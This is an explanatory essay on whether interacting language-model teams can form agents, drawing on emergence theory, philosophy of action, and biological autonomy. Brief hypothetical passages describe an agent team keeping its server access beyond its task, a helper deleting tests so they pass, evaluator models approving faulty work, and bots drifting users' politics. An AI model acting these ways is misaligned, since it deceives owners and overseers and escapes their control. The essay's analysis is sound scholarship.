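# Can interacting language models form an agent of their own, and how would its agency differ from a human's?

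## The claim and the terms it depends on

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces a plausible continuation. Since about 2023, engineers have been connecting such models to tools, so that a model's output can open a file, search the web or run code. They have also been joining several of these tool-using models into teams that split up a job and pass results around. The engineers call each member of the team an "agent" and the team a *multi-agent system*. They use "agent" broadly, for anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them toward some objective. Philosophers have mostly kept the word for beings that act for reasons, with the adult human as the standard example.

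Some researchers now think that a team of interacting models can be an agent, with an agency that no single model in it has. Some critics object that only living things are agents, because only living things have anything at stake in what they do. Others hold that the people who built and instructed the software are the ones acting. How far these positions conflict depends on what each side means by "agency", by "emergence" and by a goal's belonging to someone.

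### From one model to a team

A language model by itself takes in text, returns text and stops, keeping nothing from one call to the next. A second piece of software, the *harness*, lets the model work through a task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula agentic LLM = LLM + harness, where LLM stands for large language model. The harness writes the prompt, reads the model's answer, runs the tool that the answer calls for, saves what the next step needs, and feeds the tool's output back to the model. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) includes the repetition of these steps in its formula, agent = loop(LLM + harness).

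Suppose the model's answer is a request to open an error log. The harness opens the log and adds its contents to the next prompt. The model then outputs a request to search the code for the faulty function. The loop continues until the model outputs a message that the job is finished or the harness reaches a limit on time or cost. *Enhanced language model* here means a model with tools, a memory and a loop of this kind.

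Feng and colleagues describe a team of such agents at time $t$ as

$$S^t = (A^t, R^t, E^t, \Pi^t, x^t).$$

Here $A^t$ is the set of agents, each with its own model, harness and local state. $R^t$ is the resources they share, such as tools and databases, and $E^t$ is the environment they act on. $\Pi^t$ is the set of coordination mechanisms: how the agents divide tasks, exchange information, merge results and resolve conflicts. $x^t$ is the state of the whole system, including what is done, what has failed and which agents are free. Feng and colleagues stress that adding capable agents does not by itself produce coordination. The coordination mechanisms and the system state belong to no single member, so if a team has any agency beyond that of its members, we should look for it there.

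In practice, coordination can be quite ordinary. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an engineer's account of a team of three agents. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. A generator wrote the program one feature at a time. An evaluator clicked through the running program as a user would and graded it. The three communicated through files, and before each stage of work the generator and evaluator traded drafts until they agreed on what would count as "done". Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* describes a commercial version, in which named agents work in parallel and coordinate on a shared message board while a verifier checks their work.

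Teams can be much larger than this. Anthropic's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes sixteen agents that worked on one codebase without active human intervention. They wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, that could compile the core of the Linux operating system. At the software company Cursor, Lin (2026) compared older and newer swarms of agents building the database program SQLite from scratch in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, and found that better coordination gave similar quality at a fraction of the cost. Martin and colleagues (November 2026) reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that 1,000 agents with general tools and a shared database had reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, meaning a computer can check every step. Software and formal mathematics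 probably suit such teams because a machine can check much of the work. Researchers also let models interact to simulate human behaviour.

### A team that repairs a checkout

An invented example, similar to Anthropic's team of three, makes the arguments concrete. The owner of an online shop notices that many customers press the button to pay but never complete the order. She gives three enhanced language models (a planner, a programmer and a tester) a single instruction, to reduce failed checkouts.

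The planner reads the error logs, finds that most failures happen when the bank responds slowly, and puts a task list in a shared folder. The programmer adds an automatic retry. The tester makes trial purchases, discovers that the retry sometimes charges a customer twice, and files a report. The planner revises the list, the programmer attaches a unique number to each payment so that the bank can reject duplicates, and fewer checkouts fail.

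The owner never mentioned retries or duplicate charges. The programmer's first attempt had a fault, which the tester found but cannot fix because it can't edit the code. All three could be copies of one model with different prompts.

### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers distinguish a modest kind of emergence from a radical one, and whether agency could emerge from a team of interacting language models depends on which kind we mean.

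The modest kind is *weak emergence*. Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997) considers a system of small parts and a rule for how the parts change from one moment to the next. A large-scale property of the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the external conditions, such as the starting arrangement, but only by simulating the system. Bedau illustrates this with the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive a moment before, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three were.

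That is the whole rule. Yet five living cells in the right arrangement form a "glider", which cycles through four shapes and moves one cell diagonally with each cycle. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, roils outward and throws off debris and gliders. Does it grow forever? Nobody has a way to read the answer off the rule, so one has to let the game run. (It settles down after 1,103 steps.)

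Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, defines weak emergence more loosely, as whatever is unexpected given the lower-level principles. Gliders easily meet this definition. A lone glider is a doubtful case on Bedau's stricter definition, since anyone who has watched one cycle can predict the rest. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, argues that weakly emergent large-scale behaviour must be compressible as well as require simulation. Compressible means roughly that the behaviour has a description much shorter than a full record of it. Her added condition fits talk of goals rather well, since "the team is trying to cut failed checkouts" summarises a very long activity log in a few words.

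A property is *strongly emergent* if nobody could deduce it, even in principle, from complete knowledge of the parts and their interactions. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case. Bedau criticizes a version in which the whole exerts an irreducible influence on its own parts. He calls this idea "uncomfortably like magic" and finds no flourishing science that uses it.

Strong emergence is probably not possible in a team of language models. The models' numerical weights, the harness code, the inputs and the random draws used to pick each word together determine the team's output, so someone with a complete record of these could in principle rerun the whole episode. The claim that agency emerges in the team is therefore a claim about weak emergence, unless agency requires consciousness, in which case Chalmers's exception becomes relevant.

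Chalmers also tries out a definition that matters for engineered systems, in which a property is emergent if it is interesting and was not among the designer's goals. He borrows the example of an operating system that becomes overloaded at around 35 users, although the number 35 appears nowhere in its design. The checkout team's division of labour is not emergent by this definition, because somebody assigned the roles. The repair of the double charge is harder to classify, because somebody designed the tester to find faults, but nobody had this fault or its remedy in mind.

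### Three senses of agency

The least demanding sense is *adaptive goal-directed behaviour*. A system has it if it acts on its surroundings toward some outcome and changes course when circumstances change. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, treat the agency of software as a matter of degree and name four characteristics that raise it:

- *underspecification*, the degree to which the system can reach a given goal without instructions on how to reach it
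- *directness of impact*, the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between
- *goal-directedness*, the degree to which it acts as if someone had built it for a particular measurable objective
- *long-term planning*, the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time or look far ahead

The checkout team has a good deal of all four, though its directness of impact depends on whether the owner lets it change the live site without her approval. Computer scientists also have formal definitions of this sense of agency, under which the origin of the goal doesn't matter. The usual term for it here is *functional agency*.

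*Acting for reasons* requires more. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe identified intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense of a request for the agent's reason. In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), Donald Davidson analysed such a reason as a desire or other favourable attitude together with a belief that the action will serve it, and argued that this pair must also cause the action. For example, a man flips a switch because he wants light and believes the switch will provide it. If the light also alerts a burglar, the man had no such reason for alerting him.

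The tester in the shop can produce an answer to "Why did you reject this change?" The dispute is over whether that answer expresses any belief or desire. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) records a symposium at which the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argued that current language models reproduce patterns in linguistic data and have no beliefs, desires or intentions, however agent-like their behaviour. Jeff Sebo, another philosopher there, preferred to stop asking whether such systems are "really" agents and instead distinguished three levels of agency. Minimal agency is close to the adaptive sense, intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and rational agency adds the ability to reflect on one's beliefs and desires and revise them for reasons. An entity can have the lower levels without the higher.

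The remaining sense comes from biology and concerns *self-maintenance*. At the same symposium, Xabier Barandiaran set three conditions for an agent: it is an individual distinct from its surroundings, some outcomes matter for it, and it acts on its surroundings rather than only being affected by them. Living things meet these conditions because they must keep rebuilding themselves to survive, a process theorists call autopoiesis. A bacterium that fails to find food dies, whereas the team's software stays intact even if checkouts keep failing and the shop loses money. Barandiaran thinks current AI lacks this *biological autonomy*, and he concluded that it may be intelligence without agency.

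A system can be an agent in one sense and not in another. A bacterium maintains itself but has no reasons in Davidson's sense, while the checkout team adapts its behaviour to a goal without maintaining a body. Two people may therefore agree on every fact about what the team does and still disagree about whether to call it an agent.

### Choosing means and choosing ends

The shop owner set the goal and left the means open. Chan and colleagues' underspecification measures this freedom to choose the means to a goal that an operator or designer supplies. Anthropic's engineer gave his team of agents the same kind of freedom by constraining what they had to deliver and letting them work out how. This freedom can be wide. Given a one-sentence request for a program for making retro video games, the planner wrote a specification with sixteen features, including music and shareable links, which the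 request had not mentioned. However, the engineer had told the planner to be ambitious about scope.

Whether something is a means or an end depends partly on the level of description. Preventing double charges is a means for the checkout team as a whole, but it is the programmer's end during one task. A loose instruction also leaves room for means that the person who gave it would hate. For example, the team could reduce failed checkouts by hiding the payment button from customers whose cards are likely to fail. This would be a bad choice of means, or perhaps a misreading of the end, but the end would still have come from the owner. The team would be choosing an end only if it took up an aim that her instruction does not imply, such as keeping its access to the shop's servers, and held to that aim even where it did nothing for checkouts.

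Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, also at the symposium, argued that agency in the philosophical sense includes pursuing one's own ends, and that AI systems fall short of this because they adapt and interact but work toward goals that someone else assigned. Sebo's warning against holding AI to stricter standards than humans applies here, because biology and upbringing shape human goals too. If an outside origin were enough to stop a goal from being one's own, few human goals would qualify. Something more than origin must therefore separate an *own goal* from an *assigned goal*, and the rival views disagree about what it is.

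### The claim at three strengths

Chan and colleagues use the term *emergent agency* when emergent behaviour increases a system's agency. They adopt the view that behaviour is emergent when a system's makers induced it implicitly rather than constructing it explicitly. They treat agency as a matter of degree, so a system can gain some without crossing any threshold. The definition also applies to single systems, such as a language model that becomes able to reason step by step or to simulate the people who wrote its training data. The narrower case relevant to a team is agency that arises through its members' interaction and that no member has alone.

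*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses the term for groups and divides the phenomenon into emergent capabilities and emergent goals. One termite cannot build a mound, but a colony can. Separately from that, the goal of building a mound predicts what the colony will do, while it would be unreasonable to model a single termite as having that goal. Adding the question of whose goal it is yields three claims of increasing strength:

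1. *The capability claim:* the group does something that no member does.
2. *The single-agent claim:* the group pursues a goal as a unit.
3. *The own-goals claim:* the group has goals that belong to it, and did not simply receive them from its makers or users.

The capability claim is trivially true if read loosely, because, as Chalmers points out, even filing cabinets and decks of cards have properties that none of their parts has. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) therefore proposes a measure of *synergy* to distinguish collectives from mere aggregates of agents. Three programmers who fix three unrelated faults in a third of the time one would take are an aggregate. The group that repaired the double charge is a better candidate for a collective, because each step depended on what another member had found.

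Anthropic's engineer gave a single agent and the full team of three the same request for a game-making program. The team's run cost more than twenty times as much, but only its game was playable. When a stronger model came out, he could remove parts of the arrangement, and the evaluator was unnecessary for tasks that the new generator handled reliably alone. So what a team can do that a member cannot changes as models improve. A critic can also accept the capability claim in full and still insist that only organisms are agents, or that the shop owner is the one acting.

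The single-agent claim needs different evidence from the capability claim. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes new functionality in a group from the detection of a collection of models "acting as a single agent". Philosophers and computer scientists call a group a *collective agent* when treating it as one agent with one set of goals predicts its joint behaviour well. Suppose the tester breaks down and the other two take over the trial purchases. "This team is trying to reduce failed checkouts" would still predict events, although each member's job had changed. The goal can still be the owner's. The single-agent claim also doesn't require the capability claim, since three copies of a model might steadily pursue something that one copy could have achieved alone. Conversely, a market produces prices that no trader sets, but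 the traders don't jointly pursue a goal. In February 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reported no known example of collective agency among advanced AI agents. The nearest case it cited was a swarm of simple construction robots modelled on termites, but the paper predates the large teams of 2026.

The own-goals claim is the first whose answer depends on which sense of agency is used. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in ascribing a goal wherever doing so helps to predict behaviour. Its hypothetical example is a set of moderation bots on a social network, each instructed only to raise engagement or filter unwanted content, which together push users' political views in some direction. If that direction predicts what the bots will do next, then by Dennett's standard the group has a goal that nobody assigned. Someone who thinks agency requires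 acting for reasons would ask what the group believes and wants, and Barandiaran would ask what it stands to lose. Both could accept the description of the bots and still call the political drift a side effect. The *designer objection*, that software acts only on behalf of the people who made or directed it, is also strongest against this claim, because it concerns whose goals the software serves.

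## The case that agency can arise from interacting models

In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and twelve colleagues at IBM (2025) make a detailed case for emergent agency in systems of language models. They assume that agency comes in degrees and depends on a few abilities, and argue that interaction can give a whole system more of these abilities than any component has. If so, the system can be more of an agent than its components are, and people who test models one at a time will underestimate both what the system can do and how dangerous it could be.

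*Conversable Complexity* (2026) restates the idea for newer systems. It describes a lone language model as a static artefact, and argues that populations of models with lasting memory, shared skills and the ability to act unprompted show dynamics that isolated models lack. The claim by Miehling and colleagues is easier to test because they define agency.

### Functional agency and its grades

Their definition builds on causal work by Kenton and colleagues (2023), whose idea was roughly that an agent would behave differently if it learned that its actions had different effects. Miehling and colleagues turn this into three conditions for functional agency:

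- *Action generation:* the system uses information from its environment to produce actions that serve some objective.
- *Outcome model:* it represents how actions relate to outcomes.
- *Adaptation:* when that relation changes, it changes its behaviour so as to maintain or improve its performance.

A thermostat meets only the condition on action generation. If an electrician crosses two wires so that the heating signal starts the air conditioning, the thermostat will keep sending that signal as the cold room gets colder.

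Each condition can be met at different levels. For example, actions are *reactive* if they depend only on what the system senses at that moment, *stateful* if they depend on a running summary of the situation, and *epistemic* if they draw on flexible, abstract knowledge.

The grades of outcome model come from computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions. In the online shop, *association* is noticing that checkouts fail more often when the bank replies slowly. *Intervention* is knowing how an automatic retry would change the number of failures. A *counterfactual* is about a past case, such as whether the customer who gave up at noon would have paid if the retry had been running.

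Adaptation is *contextual* if the system adjusts to circumstances without changing how it works, *parametric* if it updates the rule that links situations to actions, and *reflective* if it can reason about that rule and switch to another strategy. Miehling and colleagues grade five systems:

| System | Action generation | Outcome model | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | reactive | none | none |
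| Self-driving car | stateful | intervention | contextual |
| Robotic gripper | stateful | intervention | parametric |
| Language model | stateful | association | contextual |
| Human | epistemic | counterfactual | reflective |

The car ranks higher than the language model on outcomes because it models the effects of steering and braking, while the language model, in their view, had only correlations between prompts and responses.

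All of this concerns autonomy in choosing the means to a goal. Miehling and colleagues explicitly set aside the stronger condition that a system generate its own goals, so the checkout team could reach the top grade in every column even if the only goal it pursued was the owner's.

They are less clear about what the system includes. They describe agency as emerging from the interactions between agents, humans and the environment, and the human in their scheme supplies the task, answers questions and approves some actions. If the shop owner is part of the system, some of its agency is hers. The mechanisms support a claim about the models only if they work while she is away.

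### How interaction could raise the grade

The most direct mechanism comes from developmental psychology. A child learns what "round" means by seeing a curve, feeling a smooth surface and tracing a circle, and the agreement between her senses helps her form a concept that doesn't depend on any one of them. Tools could do something similar for a language model. The programmer in the checkout team might infer from the code that a purchase charges the customer once, while a screenshot of a trial purchase shows an error message and the bank's test server records two charges. Comparing the three reveals a fault that wasn't apparent from the code alone.

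Miehling and colleagues also suggest, more speculatively, that an agent with less prior training might learn more general skills by exploring. Their precedent is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without human games to copy. The large software teams of 2026 instead used heavily trained models.

The argument that interacting models can reason about causes draws on a neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts what its senses will detect. When a prediction fails, the brain can revise its picture of the world or act to make the prediction come true. Acting also reveals what causes what. Suppose the planner predicts that an automatic retry will halve the failures and have no other effect. Failures fall, but refund requests rise. The team then switches the retry off for a random half of the customers, and refund requests fall only in that half.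 The team has now learned the effect of an intervention, even if each of its models learned only correlations from text.

Miehling and colleagues concede that they know of no agentic system that explicitly uses the prediction scheme from neuroscience. The checkout team can run this experiment without that scheme, using only a switch and a log.

The remaining mechanism is *metacognition*, the monitoring of one's own thinking. People detect many of their errors when new evidence lowers their confidence in a choice, and they calibrate that confidence by comparing it with other people's. Miehling and colleagues suggest that agents which share estimates of their own uncertainty could develop a shared understanding of who is reliable about what. In the shop, the programmer reports that it is 95 per cent sure the retry is safe, but the tester finds a duplicate charge in one of forty trial purchases.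 The planner records the mismatch and from then on orders extra tests whenever the programmer is confident about payments, which gives the team a check on overconfidence that the programmer itself lacks.

Of these mechanisms, only the one for monitoring depends on there being several agents, so the argument for *emergent* agency in a team rests mostly on it. A single enhanced language model could compare the code with the screenshot and switch off the retry. In those cases, the grade rises because of the connection to an environment, which any single agent with tools has. Miehling and colleagues offer the monitoring mechanism as a possibility, supported by research on humans, and say that engineers would have to design for it.

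### Can models check one another?

Anthropic's engineer found that agents grading their own work praised it confidently, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. Giving the grading to a separate agent helped, but not immediately, because the new evaluator was also a language model and was also lenient. In early runs it identified real faults, argued that they were minor, and approved the work. The engineer spent several rounds reading its logs, finding verdicts he disagreed with, and rewriting its prompt.

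The team ended up monitoring itself better than a lone agent did, as Miehling and colleagues would predict. But much of the improvement came from a human who tuned the judge until it agreed with him. The team also had far more computing available, so it is unclear how a single model would do with the same amount.

Pooling confidence, the mechanism Miehling and colleagues propose, has weaker support. It helps people because each person knows something about her own reliability that the others don't. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, looked for the same kind of self-knowledge in 20 frontier models on six benchmarks. They asked each model whether it could answer a question, then examined the cases where one model answered yes and another answered no. If a model's confidence reflects its own particular strengths, the model that answered yes should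 do better. After Moran and Whiting adjusted for some models being better overall, it hardly did. On factual questions, the models shared roughly one scale of difficulty and differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they answered no. A model's stated confidence predicted another model's performance about as well as it predicted the model's own.

The planner, programmer and tester would therefore gain little from comparing their confidence. The tester's trial purchases are much more useful, because they bring in evidence from outside the models. Moran and Whiting also found that a very simple classifier beat the model's own yes-or-no verdict on three of the six benchmarks, using only surface features of the text in which the model reasoned about its confidence. The tester may therefore learn more by reading the programmer's working notes than by asking how confident the programmer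 is.

### The grades in late 2026

Miehling and colleagues assessed the language models of early 2025 and attributed many of the models' limits to poor causal reasoning and a lack of metacognition. Newer models have improved in both areas, but unevenly.

The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-5 can describe its own decision processes about as well as humans can describe theirs, which the earlier GPT-4o could not. But *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) found almost no relation between models' stated confidence and their accuracy on factual questions. Extra training improved this in all ten models tested, so developers may be able to fix the weakness.

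The evidence on causal reasoning is harder to interpret. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) tested several frontier models on counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. They scored 48.6 to 52.2 per cent, which is near chance, but had scored 29 to 44 points higher on an older benchmark, CLadder. A simple classifier using only superficial features of the wording scored 79.1 per cent on the new questions. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) used open-ended scenarios, on which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best but were still far from perfect. The makers of both models have since released stronger ones.

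These scores seem inconsistent with the compiler and the machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that teams of models have produced. Repairing a program requires working out what it would have done if a line had been different. One explanation is that a benchmark question gives the model only text to work from, while an agent with a test server can make the change and see the result. If so, "association" may still describe how some models answer abstract questions from text alone, but it is the wrong grade for the same models when they have tools.

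The "contextual" level now looks too low for adaptation. Anthropic's engineer asked his agents for a website for a Dutch art museum, and in the tenth round the generator scrapped a polished conventional page and built a three-dimensional gallery with doorways between the rooms. Miehling and colleagues count this kind of change in strategy as reflective, although the engineer had told the generator to decide after each round whether to refine its design or start again. Anthropic also describes a process called "dreaming", which helps Claude organise its memory and correct mistakes.

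Whether current models qualify for the grade "epistemic" in action generation depends on whether their knowledge amounts to belief, and Hattiangadi denies that it does. The definition was meant to avoid the dispute about acting for reasons, but this grade brings that dispute into it.

Even if we judge every part of the argument generously, it supports only the capability claim. Determining whether a team also pursues a goal as a unit requires a formal test like the one proposed in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026).

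### A threshold for agency

A scale of agency doesn't specify when a system becomes an agent. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024), the philosopher Van Lier and the physicist Muñoz-Gil argue that there should be a threshold, because people treat agents differently from things that merely resemble them. We rely on machines but may trust agents, and we expect different things of each. They wanted a threshold that humans and higher animals pass and that doesn't exclude software in advance by requiring life or consciousness.

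They begin with the idea that some things are *up to* an agent. It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. What is up to an agent at a given moment depends on three factors:

- its *accessible history*, meaning what it has learned and achieved as an individual
- its *adaptive repertoire*, the ways it can interact with its surroundings, which it can extend
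- its *external environment*

The agent's actions and goals in turn change its history, repertoire and environment, which then shape what it does next. Two agents of the same type therefore come to behave differently. An observer who knows an agent's type can predict the range of its likely behaviour but not exactly what it will do.

In the model, every autonomous system has *pre-given* goals from its designer or, metaphorically, from nature, and an agent can also develop new goals while pursuing these. A capuchin monkey that learns to get food by cracking things open with a stone may start trying to crack open every object it finds. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil call such behaviour *authentic* because it comes from that animal's own experience. By the same standard, they don't count single-celled organisms as agents, since these maintain themselves but react in ways determined by their kind. This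 directly conflicts with Barandiaran's view that self-maintenance is what agency requires.

The language models of 2024 did not meet the threshold either. Developers prepared them for particular uses and decided what they should learn and how, so each model was an example of a type and had little history of its own. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil thought engineers could supply the missing parts by combining two designs from 2023.

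### The party in Smallville

Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, built a simulated town called Smallville with 25 inhabitants, all run by the model behind the ChatGPT of the time. Each inhabitant, or *generative agent*, has a *memory stream*, a list in plain language of everything it has observed and done. The list is too long for a prompt, so the software scores each memory and retrieves the best:

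$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{importance} + \text{relevance}$$

The software scales each term to a range of 0 to 1. Recency falls with every game hour since the software last retrieved the memory. The language model rates the event's importance from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up). Relevance measures how close the memory's meaning is to the current situation.

Two or three times a day, when enough important events have accumulated, the software prompts the model to draw general conclusions from recent memories. An inhabitant with many memories of reading about gentrification might get the *reflection* that he is dedicated to his research. The software stores reflections in the memory stream, along with the daily *plans* that the model writes and revises in response to events.

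Before the simulation began, Park and colleagues gave every inhabitant a paragraph about its job, character and relationships. They also gave Isabella the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party at her café from five to seven, gave Maria a crush on Klaus, and made Sam a candidate for mayor. The simulation then ran for two game days without further intervention.

The number of inhabitants who knew about the party rose from one to thirteen, and the number who knew of Sam's candidacy rose from one to eight. The share of possible pairs who knew of each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74. Maria helped Isabella decorate the café and invited Klaus to the party. Five of the twelve inhabitants who had heard about the party from others came. When Park and colleagues interviewed the seven who didn't, three cited other commitments and four expressed interest but had made no plan to go.

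The party was an assigned goal, and so was the romance behind Maria's invitation. Nobody had scripted the invitations, the decorating or the guests' changes of plan. For Isabella, these were means to the party. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil count a guest's decision to attend as a new goal, since it came from an encounter during the simulation and from the guest's own memories. They conclude that one could call the inhabitants genuine agents within the simulation.

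Park and colleagues disagreed, comparing the inhabitants to animated Disney characters, whose behaviour is believable but does "not imply genuine agency". Their main controlled experiment also measured believability. A hundred people ranked interview answers, and the full design scored 29.89 on a rating scale, against 21.21 for a version without memories, plans or reflections and 22.95 for human crowdworkers playing the characters. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil take the drop as evidence that history and planning matter to agency, but it only shows that they make the characters more convincing to an audience, just as a character in a novel is more convincing if she remembers the previous chapter.

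### From the simulated town to the laboratory

Smallville's inhabitants can act only inside a game. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil use Coscientist as an example of a system whose actions can reach the physical world. Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues built it to plan and run chemical experiments, and describe it in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (2023). Its central model, the Planner, can issue four commands: search the web, run code, consult documentation and carry out an experiment. Other language models search the web and summarise documents, so Coscientist is itself a small system of interacting models.

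In one test, Boiko and colleagues asked Coscientist to perform two standard reactions that join carbon compounds. It looked up the conditions, calculated the volumes and wrote a program for a liquid-handling robot. The program failed because it used the wrong name for a function of the heater-shaker, which was released after the Planner's training data ended. Coscientist consulted the documentation, corrected the program and ran it. Chemical analysis found the intended products of both reactions. People carried the plates between machines but made none of the decisions.

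Coscientist is a good example of functional agency because it found that an action did not have the effect its program assumed, and changed the action. It still failed van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's test because its set of modules was fixed and it kept no memory between experiments.

They therefore proposed a system with Coscientist's modules, the memory of a generative agent, and the ability to write new modules for itself. It would start from a *seed memory* describing its role and aims. They thought it would be hard to decide how detailed to make the seed, because it is the place to instil good conduct, but a very detailed one could stunt the system's development as an individual.

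Their candidate is one agent built from several models. Their argument would apply to the checkout team only if the team as a whole had a history and a repertoire that worked together in this way. A shared folder and a common set of tools might provide these.

By late 2026 engineers have most of the parts for such a system. Agents keep memories between tasks and write their own tools, but engineers still have to show that a system like this develops new goals from its own history. Suppose the checkout team has stored the lesson that retries can charge customers twice. Months later the owner asks for faster product pages, and the team first checks the refund form for duplicate payments, which has nothing to do with her request. The models might have learned this caution in training. To test that, one could give the same request to a copy of the team with an empty memory. If only the team with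 the memory checks the form, the aim came from its own history, which is what van Lier and Muñoz-Gil mean by authentic.

### Do agentic systems revise their own goals?

Haidemariam (2026), in *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, goes further and claims that agentic systems already generate and revise goals of their own. The article, in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this *synthetic teleology* and expresses it in an equation:

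$$G_{t+1} = f(G_t, S_t, \Delta_t, E_t)$$

Here $G_t$ is the system's goal at time $t$, $S_t$ is what it senses of its situation, $\Delta_t$ is the gap between the two, and $E_t$ is the set of constraints, such as safety rules and budgets. The function $f$ produces the next goal. In ordinary optimisation the goal stays fixed and only the actions change.

Haidemariam illustrates this with an imagined agent whose task is to survey agentic AI in finance. It finds few papers on finance, registers a large gap, and changes its goal to a general survey with a subsection on finance. According to Haidemariam, the agent has revised its own objective.

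The equation fits too many systems to establish that. It also fits a thermostat that lowers its target temperature when a sensor detects that the house is empty, since the next target depends on the present one, the state of the house, the gap and a rule about saving energy. Few people would say this thermostat has a purpose of its own. Haidemariam could reply that an engineer fixed the thermostat's rule in advance, but an engineer also supplies $f$ in the proposed agents, as prompts that tell a model to criticise its progress and edit its goal.

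Haidemariam defines an "own objective" as a goal that works as an internal control variable, governed by feedback instead of direct command. On that definition, the claim that interacting models can form a system with its own objective is close to trivial, and it doesn't address the dispute about what makes a goal belong to a system.

The survey example is also weak evidence that the agent had a goal of its own. The agent broadened the topic because the literature was thin, presumably to give the user something useful. If that was what she wanted, the agent changed only how it pursued her goal, and if she wanted a survey of finance or nothing, it made a mistake. The evidence would be stronger if the agent kept to the broader survey after someone gave it a hundred papers on finance and repeated the original request.

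Haidemariam proposes measurements, including how well a goal survives disturbances and whether revisions reduce the gap, but reports no results. Haidemariam concedes that validation has so far consisted mainly of specification and "conceptual benchmarking". The article cites existing programs such as AutoGPT, which breaks an objective into subtasks and revises its plan, but AutoGPT chooses only the means to that objective. Haidemariam also writes that such systems operate "as if they possessed intrinsic goals", which a defender of the designer objection could accept.

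Miehling and colleagues limit their definition to means, but they have a better argument for some autonomy of ends. When one agent breaks up a task and gives part of it to another, the second agent gets its goal from a model instead of a person. They conclude that even two agents together have a degree of goal autonomy that neither has alone. With each further delegation, the human's original request constrains the next subgoal less.

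In the shop, the owner wants fewer failed checkouts, the planner tells the programmer to add a retry that avoids duplicate charges, and the programmer tells a helper to make all the tests pass. The helper could do that by deleting the tests. A long chain can end in a goal that no person chose and that the owner would reject. This would be the team's own goal only if the team held on to it, and a goal that changes at every handover is more like a miscommunication. Van Duijn and colleagues describe recent open-ended simulations in which agents interact without assigned roles. These simulations are a better place to look for goals that last.

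## The case that only living things are agents

Several biologists and philosophers think that all goals ultimately come from a living thing's need to keep itself alive, so a system can have goals of its own only if it makes and maintains itself. People make and maintain language models, so in this view a team of models would not be an agent, however well it did its task.

These critics can accept that the checkout team has functional agency, but they deny that this is enough to make it an agent. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (Gardner and Baulin, 2025) distinguishes *agentic* from *agential* systems. Agentic systems appear to pursue goals by themselves, while agential systems are fully autonomous because they produce and maintain themselves. Gardner and Baulin call today's language-model agents agentic and think that arguably only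 organisms are agential.

The words are useful, but they don't settle the dispute. If "agential" means self-producing, then by definition the checkout team is not agential. The critics still have to show that agency depends on self-production.

### How a cell comes to have goals

The argument begins with how a cell stays in existence, which *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) describes as a circle. The cell's metabolism makes proteins, fats and the units of DNA. The proteins then fold into enzymes and the fats assemble into membranes, but only if the chemistry inside the cell is right. The membrane keeps the chemistry right by controlling what enters and leaves, which allows metabolism to continue. The cell is therefore always making itself, a process that the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named autopoiesis in the 1970s.

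A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while. Theorists distinguish a cell from a flame using the idea of a *constraint*, which is anything that limits how a process can unfold, as a pipe limits where water can flow. The wick constrains the flame, but the flame did not make the wick. A cell uses energy to build its own constraints, such as enzymes that speed up some reactions and not others. It has *closure of constraints* if each constraint depends on at least one other to produce it and helps produce at least one other. A cell's enzymes meet this condition collectively, because they run the metabolism and gene regulation that produce enzymes. A cell with closure still constantly needs matter and energy from outside.

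The arrangement is also *precarious*, because a cell that stops working falls apart. The philosopher Hans Jonas called the condition of living things "needful freedom", meaning that they have some independence from their surroundings but, as a result, always need something. Jaeger argues that a program has no such needs. Someone can store, delete and reload it without affecting how well it runs.

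Precariousness is supposed to explain how a chemical system can have goals. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) gives the example of a bacterium in a sugar solution. Sugar sustains the bacterium and certain poisons break down its membrane, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it, whatever an observer thinks. This standard comes from the way the bacterium keeps itself alive, and the bacterium acts on it when it swims toward the sugar. Its most basic goal is to stay alive, and nobody assigned it that goal.

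None of this requires thought. *Agency at the Interface* (Horibe and Suzuki, 2025) cites the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which turns down its genes for respiration when it gets warmer, in anticipation of losing oxygen. It doesn't need beliefs about oxygen to do this.

### Is survival really the source of goals?

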